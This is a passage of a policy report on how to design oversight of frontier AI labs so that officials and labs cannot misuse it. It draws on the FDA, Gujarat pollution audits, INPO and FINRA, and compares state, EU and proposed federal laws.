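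Drug regulators may rush approvals for reasons other than industry fees, so a regulator with no industry money might rush as well. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, though no law set those dates. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including deaths.

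This evidence doesn't prove that the deadlines did more harm than good, because the study didn't try to measure the benefit of faster access to medicines. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit could outweigh the damage.

The FDA now depends heavily on industry fees. They made up almost half of its budget in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). In 2026 they provided $1,813 million of the $2,498 million for its human drugs programme. The agency and the industry negotiate the terms every five years, and Congress must then renew the law. Companies get far more of the agency's time in these talks than patients do. The log in FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists more than 50 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other interested groups.

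Some features of the system limit the industry's influence. The log is public and lists the topics of each session. The FDA can't collect or spend drug fees unless Congress provides a minimum amount of public money, so legislators can't gradually replace all of it with fees. The fee pays for a review whatever the reviewers decide, and the agency can meet its deadline by turning a drug down. The industry still gets much of what it wants. The proposed terms for 2028 to 2032, which the FDA released in August, keep the existing review timelines, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by the biotechnology trade association BIO.

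A newer FDA programme shows the risk of letting officials choose which companies get faster reviews. In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers for unusually fast reviews. The FDA has said it gives them for products whose makers agreed to steps such as lowering prices or moving manufacturing to the United States. These aims may be good, but they are unrelated to drug safety, so officials were using the speed of a safety review as a bargaining tool. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* reports experts' fears that a voucher could be a "lucrative gift" to a favoured company.

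McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA has awarded 22 vouchers, but none since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. The health department says the pilot continues. If the programme did stop when Makary left, it probably depended too much on him.

The FDA's experience suggests that short deadlines for AI testing, which reduce officials' leverage, may also rush testers into missing dangers. The 30-day limit in the June order carries less risk of a rushed approval, because American testers don't approve models. But they may run out of time and report that they found nothing, and the lab may then quote that report to reassure the public.

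### Who pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that a factory could buy a report for less than the measurements would cost, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and barely read them.

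The rules already required auditors to have technical qualifications, limited them to three years in a row at the same factory, and allowed the regulator to strike them off for false reports. But the factory still chose and paid the auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

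| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Independent re-checks | None that affected auditors | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Under the old system, 29% of the readings that researchers checked were falsely reported as meeting the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring better auditors.

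The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, surveyors took 2,953 pollution samples from 408 factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest factories improved most. They stood to lose the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

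This is the strongest evidence from any of these industries, but the experiment tested several changes together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees or re-checks. They argue that the changes support each other. Without re-checks, for instance, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. Researchers also raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment didn't show who would pay for it permanently.

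The package would be hard to apply to AI. The re-checkers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas two competent evaluators can disagree about what a model's test results mean. Gujarat could also choose at random from dozens of audit firms, while very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. And METR takes no money from labs but depends on them for access, which central payment wouldn't change, so an AI version would have to assign access as well as money.

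The re-checks should transfer best to AI. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests without the lab knowing in advance which ones. This would catch careless or dishonest testing, but it would miss a danger that neither evaluator looked for.

### Supervised self-regulation: reactors and stockbrokers

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who don't like their own plants to be near the bottom. Poor grades can also raise a company's insurance premiums.

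Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a nuclear plant's owner fix its problems. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner didn't make the necessary changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO knew the plant better than the NRC did, but its criticism had far more effect once the NRC had acted.

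American reactors have become much more reliable since 1980, when a typical one shut down automatically about seven times a year. By the 2000s this happened less than once a year. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can separate the two effects. INPO also failed to catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Securities firms face more formal self-regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. With few exceptions, a firm can't sell securities to the American public unless it belongs to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

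FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had similar powers but failed badly. Nasdaq dealers used to quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC found in 1996 that the association had known of evidence of misconduct and had not acted properly. It censured the association and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

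The association's power to expel members didn't help investors while dealers had so much influence over it. The abuse came to light because outsiders could see the prices, and the association reformed because the SEC could punish it. Firms also need protection from being ruined by FINRA, a private body that their competitors help to run. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm under an expedited procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

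The September accord lacks most of what makes these bodies work. Labs don't inspect each other, nobody can expel a lab from the market, and no government agency reviews the auditors' reports. INPO would also be hard to copy. Most nuclear companies had local monopolies when they founded it, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers. Labs compete fiercely, so they have more to lose from candour. But they share one of the nuclear companies' motives, since a disaster at one lab could bring harsh rules for all of them.

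### Where the lessons agree and where they conflict

Independent measurement mattered more often than the regulator's place in government. Californian fares, unannounced pollution readings and Nasdaq prices all exposed problems that insiders had missed or tolerated. This suggests that letting several outsiders test AI models is better than relying on one perfectly independent agency. But good information helped most when someone could also act on it. The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down, and Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO until the NRC closed the plant.

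The evidence is less helpful on who should fund the regulator. Either source of money can influence the agency's priorities, since fees give the industry leverage and public funding gives it to politicians. The FDA's rule on minimum public funding is a sensible compromise, but nobody has tested whether it improves the agency's decisions.

Nuclear companies are probably more honest with INPO because it keeps their grades confidential, but that confidentiality also prevents the public from knowing whether INPO is too lenient. The Nasdaq dealers, by contrast, were caught through public data. A confidential system for AI would need at least one outside body with full access to the results and no stake in the industry's reputation.

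The hardest conflict is over a regulator's power to block companies from operating. The Civil Aeronautics Board used that power to keep out competing airlines, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed it to deal with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

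## Which designs keep AI oversight from becoming a bargaining tool?

Lawmakers can let officials stop a dangerous model and still make that power harder to misuse. They can also make testers harder for a lab or a politician to influence.

### Criteria, reasons and deadlines

Published criteria address the risk that officials will single out a lab they dislike. Before any particular model is at issue, lawmakers or an agency decide which models the rules cover, what testers will measure and which results justify a restriction. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require an agency to hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards and forbid it from helping or hurting a developer for reasons unrelated to the risks.

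Officials may have to keep the test questions secret even if they publish the criteria. More troubling, they can write a neutral-sounding rule that fits only one lab. In June, by one official's account, a rule covering every model better at hacking than Mythos Preview would have applied only to Anthropic. Setting the criteria before anyone knows whose model will meet them first helps, but officials can often guess because there are so few leading labs.

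A duty to give written reasons commits officials to an explanation that a judge can examine. Most American agencies have this duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. But Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of that law in 2018. A lab that challenged an order like the one of 12 June would therefore have to make a harder argument, for example that the Commerce Department had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

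This exemption could defeat almost any other reform, because officials could use export controls to bypass an AI law with fair procedures. Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of AI oversight. The exemption is useful because the government may need to stop a shipment to a hostile army before a judge can review the case. But suspending a model that millions of people use is quite different from stopping a shipment, and Congress could write a separate rule for such suspensions.

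Under the strictest option in Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to ask a court to impose any penalty. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a restriction first, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Judges would then have to settle technical disputes quickly, and they tend to defer to the government on national security.

Deadlines limit how long officials can hold up a model, but the law must also specify what happens when a deadline passes. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. If CAISI didn't finish in time, the lab could release the model without penalty. In an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on this blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would then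 be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which seems better as long as officials can use it only once for each model.

Beier and MacCarthy would treat a lab's safety audit as approved if officials hadn't acted on it by a set date. They borrow this from American merger law, under which companies notify the government of a large merger and then wait, usually for 30 days. Merging companies often give officials more time to avoid a lawsuit. A lab that feared an export order would probably do the same, so a deadline protects labs only if they can safely refuse an extension. Deadlines may also rush testers, as they seem to have rushed American drug reviewers.

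### Private contacts and public claims

For most pending rules, anyone who lobbies the Federal Communications Commission privately must file a summary within two business days. A similar log for AI would have named the five other companies that contacted the administration about Fable 5 on 11 and 12 June. Outsiders could then have checked whether any of them competed with Anthropic.

A log could also deter honest warnings, because an engineer who finds a flaw in a rival's model might want to stay anonymous. Officials could delay publication for a few weeks and withhold the names of individual whistleblowers. Covering the President would be harder, because he could claim that his conversations are privileged. The calls that stopped the May draft order went to him, so the log might omit the lobbying that matters most.

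Labs sometimes quote test results selectively. One simple remedy is to copy the rule for American share prospectuses, which must state that the Securities and Exchange Commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. Regulators could require a lab that mentions a government test to add a similar statement and link to the testers' own summary. A complete ban on mentioning tests would be worse, because it would also hide bad results. American banks face a similar restriction. They may not reveal the ratings their supervisors give them, so they can't boast about good ratings, but their customers can't learn about bad ones either.

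Evaluators need the right to publish too. Anthropic's framework would let them publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the lab treated them. But its examples of confidential information include a model's architecture, cost and size, and a lab could claim that a lot of embarrassing evidence falls into those categories. OpenAI's blueprint allows "appropriate redactions", which Khan thinks could cover almost anything. Khan wants labs to file an unredacted version with a regulator, and wants someone other than the lab to settle disputes about what the public can see.

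Public-interest groups can use a published record to catch what officials miss or ignore. In the early 1990s, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that such groups should have the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same right to sue. California's SB 53 provides a little of this information by requiring AI labs to publish their safety frameworks. In February 2026, a watchdog called The Midas Project used OpenAI's published framework to accuse the company of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that, in the group's view, the framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The Midas Project couldn't sue OpenAI under SB 53 because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

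Some American environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act, let citizens sue polluters if the government doesn't act after 60 days' notice. An AI law could do the same. The main danger is that a lab would quietly pay a group to sue its rival, so groups that sue should have to disclose who funds them.

### Protecting the testers

Separating testing from purchasing and promotion would protect testers from some pressure, but OpenAI's blueprint would bring these jobs closer together. CAISI's director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official, and federal agencies could use only models that had undergone a recognised evaluation.

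The restriction on purchases is sensible because the government shouldn't run untested models on its computers. But a delay at CAISI would then make a lab lose government sales, even though CAISI couldn't block the model's public release. Khan also warns that agencies might end up buying only from a few established companies. Congress could reduce both problems by letting any of several qualified evaluators clear a model for government use.

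Testers also need secure funding. According to Khan, a House draft from June implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects classified computing facilities and experts' salaries to be the biggest difficulties, because running tests takes far less computing than training a model. Congress could commit the money for several years. This would make it harder for a lab's allies or an angry White House to cut funding after an unwelcome report, but it would also protect the funding of an agency that does its job badly.

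Limits on overseers taking jobs at companies they oversaw are harder to design for AI than for most industries. A senior American bank examiner can't work for a bank they examined until a year after leaving the government. There are thousands of banks, but an AI tester may have examined every leading lab within the past year. A strict ban could leave that person with no suitable employer, and many experts would refuse to become testers. A narrower rule could cover only labs whose evaluations the tester had led, with the tester's salary paid during the wait.

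For outside evaluators, Anthropic suggests a common industry fund, government ratings, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases. A similar package worked well for factory audits in Gujarat. But a government that rates evaluators gains some power over them. An evaluator that cleared a lab the President disliked might get a lower rating next time, so evaluators would need published criteria and a right of appeal as much as labs do. Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, though it could try much of this without a law.

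Khan proposes a simpler alternative, in which the government tests frontier models itself. Governments usually license private auditors because there are too many companies for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government testing would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a lab pays its auditor. However, officials would also hold more of the evidence, so this option is much safer if outsiders can repeat some of the tests.

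### Several testers, one veto

A single agency that knows everything about a firm can offer to keep all of it secret. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that dividing the information between two regulators can make such a deal less attractive. Neither regulator knows what the other has found, so a firm that pays one to stay silent may gain nothing.

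As a hypothetical example, suppose that hiding a flaw is worth $10 million to a lab, and that a second tester has a 60% chance of finding and reporting it. The first tester's silence is then worth at most $4 million to the lab. Most of this protection disappears if the testers share their findings and make decisions together. Khan has a related worry about OpenAI's proposal for common audit standards across jurisdictions, which would save labs from doing the same work twice but leave the industry with only one set of standards to influence.

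The argument applies to information but reverses when a lab needs permission. In *Corruption* (1993), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny considered a firm that needs permits from several independent agencies. Each agency can demand a bribe without regard to what the others charge, and the total may be higher than a single corrupt agency would demand. Similarly, if three agencies could each delay a model, the third could still do so after a lab had satisfied the other two.

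**It makes sense to have several bodies that can test a model and publish the results, but only one that can stop it.** The United States in 2026 is closer to the opposite. The Commerce Department has suspended a lab's models, the Pentagon has blacklisted the same lab, and bills in Congress would give similar powers to other departments.

### How do the existing laws compare?

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
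|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| Who imposes penalties | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
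| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Independent evaluation | Not required | Not required | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts |

California's SB 53 requires the largest labs to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. State officials can't easily use these duties as a bargaining tool, because they can't delay a release and must persuade a court to impose even a small fine. But labs write the frameworks themselves, so a lab can make its own easy to follow by promising little. Illinois has gone further. According to Beier and MacCarthy, it enacted the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

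New York's law has no enforcement record yet. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to assess the labs, while the attorney general brings any lawsuits. This separation is useful because Maria Vullo, the official in the National Rifle Association's Supreme Court case, once ran that department. The office can still pressure a lab, but it can't fine one on its own.

The EU's rules give officials far more power. A lab with $40 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. But the AI Act also limits the Commission's discretion. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and a lab can contest that presumption. Labs have a right to be heard before the Commission fines them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase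 a fine.

The European Commission's oversight of AI labs is poorly separated from its other work, because it also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. It could treat an American lab leniently in exchange for a better trade deal, or harshly to gain an advantage in the talks. Companies that build products on a lab's model have a formal right to complain about the lab to the AI Office, but the AI Act gives campaign groups no equivalent right.

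The Commission's record is too short to show whether these fears are justified. Its powers to investigate and fine these labs began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the labs' duties took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring software, but it left these dates unchanged.

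The American state laws are therefore hard to misuse largely because they give officials little power. Even the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws want more than those laws require. In Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they responded to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face by asking labs for an independently verified agreement to pace development.

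### Who would gain discretion from a federal law?

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Who would gain the most discretion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody, under the blueprint itself | CAISI over how to test, and labs over whether to release |
| FRONTIER Act | Its main tools are rules, audits and fines | A Commerce under secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | The Department of Homeland Security |
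| Anthropic's framework, with its strictest safeguards | A court, at an agency's request | Evaluators, and the agency that decides who is qualified |
| Senate draft, September | The government, subject to challenge in court | Negotiators had not settled this |
| Ball's private governance | Nobody | Private regulators, and the commission that licenses them |

OpenAI proposes letting CAISI evaluate models and recommend changes, but not block releases. Labs would have to publish CAISI's findings and their own responses. Without a veto, CAISI would have little leverage to extract concessions from labs. Khan objects that this design protects poorly against catastrophe, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a disaster.

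CAISI's lack of a veto would also protect labs less than it seems, because the same Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI and export controls, and a critical CAISI report could become the basis for another export order. OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before the June suspension and could hardly have foreseen this risk, but any revised version should address it.

The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks once the federal system was in place. Khan worries that Congress would override the state laws immediately but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify evaluators, leaving no working rules in the meantime. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the House draft in June included a three-year restriction on state laws. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own framework, and only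 for the specific functions the law covered.

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the frontier-model part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that begin at 10²⁶ operations and increase with a developer's size. An under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules, assess incident reports, and license the private organisations that check the largest labs. The under secretary could also change the thresholds by rule.

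This would concentrate a lot of discretion in one person, and in the department that issued the June letter. A valuable counterweight, described in a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A Commerce official who wanted to protect a favoured lab couldn't stop California from suing it, but state lawsuits wouldn't help a lab that Commerce had treated too harshly.

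The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a lab to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Its sponsors introduced it after the attack on Hugging Face. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so an identical attack apparently wouldn't trigger that power. The exclusion protects labs that test their models aggressively, but it should end when a model gets out of the test.

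Anthropic's framework describes several ways to block unsafe models and lets lawmakers choose among them. In the most cautious version, the agency could go to court only if a lab hadn't completed the required reports, if the outside evaluator was biased, unqualified, or given too little time or access, or if the lab or its evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't act on its own judgment that a model was dangerous.

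These limits would make it hard for an official to invent a danger, but they would also stop CAISI from acting on a real one that both the lab and its evaluator had missed. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal, which makes random assignment much more important than its optional status in the framework implies.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The thresholds in Anthropic's proposal are some evidence against that accusation. The proposal would cover only developers that trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The small companies that David Sacks worries about would be exempt.

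In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to require labs to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block some unsafe models, and let labs challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. A right to sue after a block protects a lab much less than a rule that the government must go to court first, because the lab loses sales while it waits for a ruling.

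Ball's proposal would divide the power differently. Labs that accept oversight by private regulators would get protection from lawsuits in return. A government commission would license several competing regulators but have no broad power to make rules. To discourage labs from all choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every lab that used that regulator would lose its protection.

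This would make it difficult for an official to punish one lab quietly. But because revoking a regulator's licence would also hurt innocent labs, the commission might hesitate even when the regulator deserved it. If one regulator oversaw most of the industry, the commission might never revoke its licence. Ball's plan also gives nobody the power to stop a model in an emergency, so it would have to work alongside some other law.

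### Agency independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended the usual American way of protecting a regulator from the President. Since 1935 Congress had been able to create commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service didn't fit his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled the 1935 decision.

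On the same day, in another case, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack. But the ruling matters more for future designs than for current ones, because CAISI and the export-control bureau never had this protection.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation, prescribe procedures, set a minimum number of members for any decision, or require more than a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On a commission with members from both parties, a supermajority rule could require the President's party to win at least one vote from the other side.

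If a supermajority rule required the votes of four-fifths of the members in office, the President could dismiss the opposition's members and meet the requirement with the rest. Requiring four votes out of five seats would prevent this, but vacancies could then stop the commission from acting at all, which is dangerous for a body that has to respond to emergencies. To reduce that danger, an emergency order could take effect without the vote and expire unless the commission approved it within days.

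The ruling also leaves some room for an independent tester. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether its rule covers functions outside the executive branch, such as those of legislative agencies. Congress could therefore place a testing body in the legislative branch, alongside its auditor, GAO. That body could publish its findings, but someone else would have to punish labs or make them hand over their models, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law.

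Ball's commission would also need changes. He wants Congress to appoint some of its members, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress can't appoint officials who enforce the law. The President could also dismiss any members he had appointed. The private regulators would be better protected from him, but he could still put pressure on them if he controlled the commission.

Courts and state attorneys general remain outside the President's control, so after *Slaughter*, a federal law that gives them a role is a better safeguard than one that only designates an agency as independent.

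### Secrecy and scarce expertise

When evidence has to stay secret, a judge can read it in private, and lawyers with security clearances can argue about it on a lab's behalf. But a judge who hears only from the government's experts will usually believe them, so the court would need its own technical adviser. It could also order a second evaluator to repeat the government's tests.

There may not be enough experts to divide oversight among several bodies. A lab, an agency, an outside evaluator and a court would compete for the same few people, and the labs can pay the most. A country with one good team of testers might reasonably let that team finish an evaluation before creating more bodies to check its work.

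Officials also can't apply criteria that nobody has defined. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents they must report. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be even harder to define, because there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measurements with the labs. Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", so the labs could influence the law's effect without any change to the statute. Publishing the methods and giving CAISI the final decision on them would reduce this risk.

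### The June suspension under a different law

Suppose that Congress had passed a law with these invented terms before June 2026:

- An agency can restrict a model for up to seven days if it believes that a catastrophe may be imminent.
- Within three days, it must give its evidence to the lab and a judge, and publish a summary.
- The restriction ends on the seventh day unless the judge finds that the risk justifies it.
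- The agency must publish any conditions for lifting the restriction.
- Export controls on models must follow the same procedure.

Little would have changed on 12 June. Officials could still have acted on Amazon's report within a day, and Anthropic might still have had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. The company would have had no chance to argue its case first, which is unavoidable if officials really believe the danger is immediate.

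By 15 June, officials would have to say who had tested the flaw and what the testers had found. They would also need separate reasons for suspending Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. If their real concern was one partner's suspected ties to China, they could restrict that partner's access and leave the model online for the others. They would also have to explain why protecting the models from foreign spies required cutting off Anthropic's own foreign employees.

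Anthropic could reply with its tests of other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The judge could ask CAISI to repeat those tests, and by 19 June would have some of the evidence that is still secret. If GPT-5.5 revealed just as much, officials would have to explain why they had restricted only one lab.

The cost to Anthropic would depend heavily on the judge. Assume that each day offline costs $20 million, and that the suspension lasts 18 days if the judge upholds it, because Anthropic needs that long to finish its new filter. If q is the chance that the judge upholds the order, the expected loss is

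(7 + 11q) × $20 million.

The actual 18-day suspension would have cost $360 million at this rate. Under the new law, the expected loss is $184 million if q is 0.2 and $316 million if q is 0.8. The law would therefore save Anthropic little money if the judge is deferential, although the public would still get an explanation.

The D.C. Circuit's deference in the Pentagon case suggests that q could be high. A judge with a week to rule on a possible cyberweapon might be just as deferential, especially if wrongly ruling for Anthropic could help a foreign army.

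The most cautious version of Anthropic's own proposal would let the agency act only on listed violations, which don't include a jailbreak that another company reports after launch. Officials couldn't have restricted either model unless Anthropic or its evaluator had agreed that the flaw created a significant risk of catastrophe. That would have been good if Anthropic was right about the flaw, but possibly terrible if it was wrong. A brief emergency power that lets officials act on their own assessment seems worth the risk of misuse, provided it actually expires.

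The law also wouldn't stop officials who are hostile to Anthropic from ordering a suspension for that reason. They could then find respectable reasons for it, and the judge wouldn't normally see their private messages. Nor would the law stop them from suggesting, in a phone call, that the company's other problems with the government might become easier if it cooperated. With its share sale approaching, Anthropic might well agree to their terms over the weekend of 13 June, before officials had published any reasons or the judge had read any evidence.
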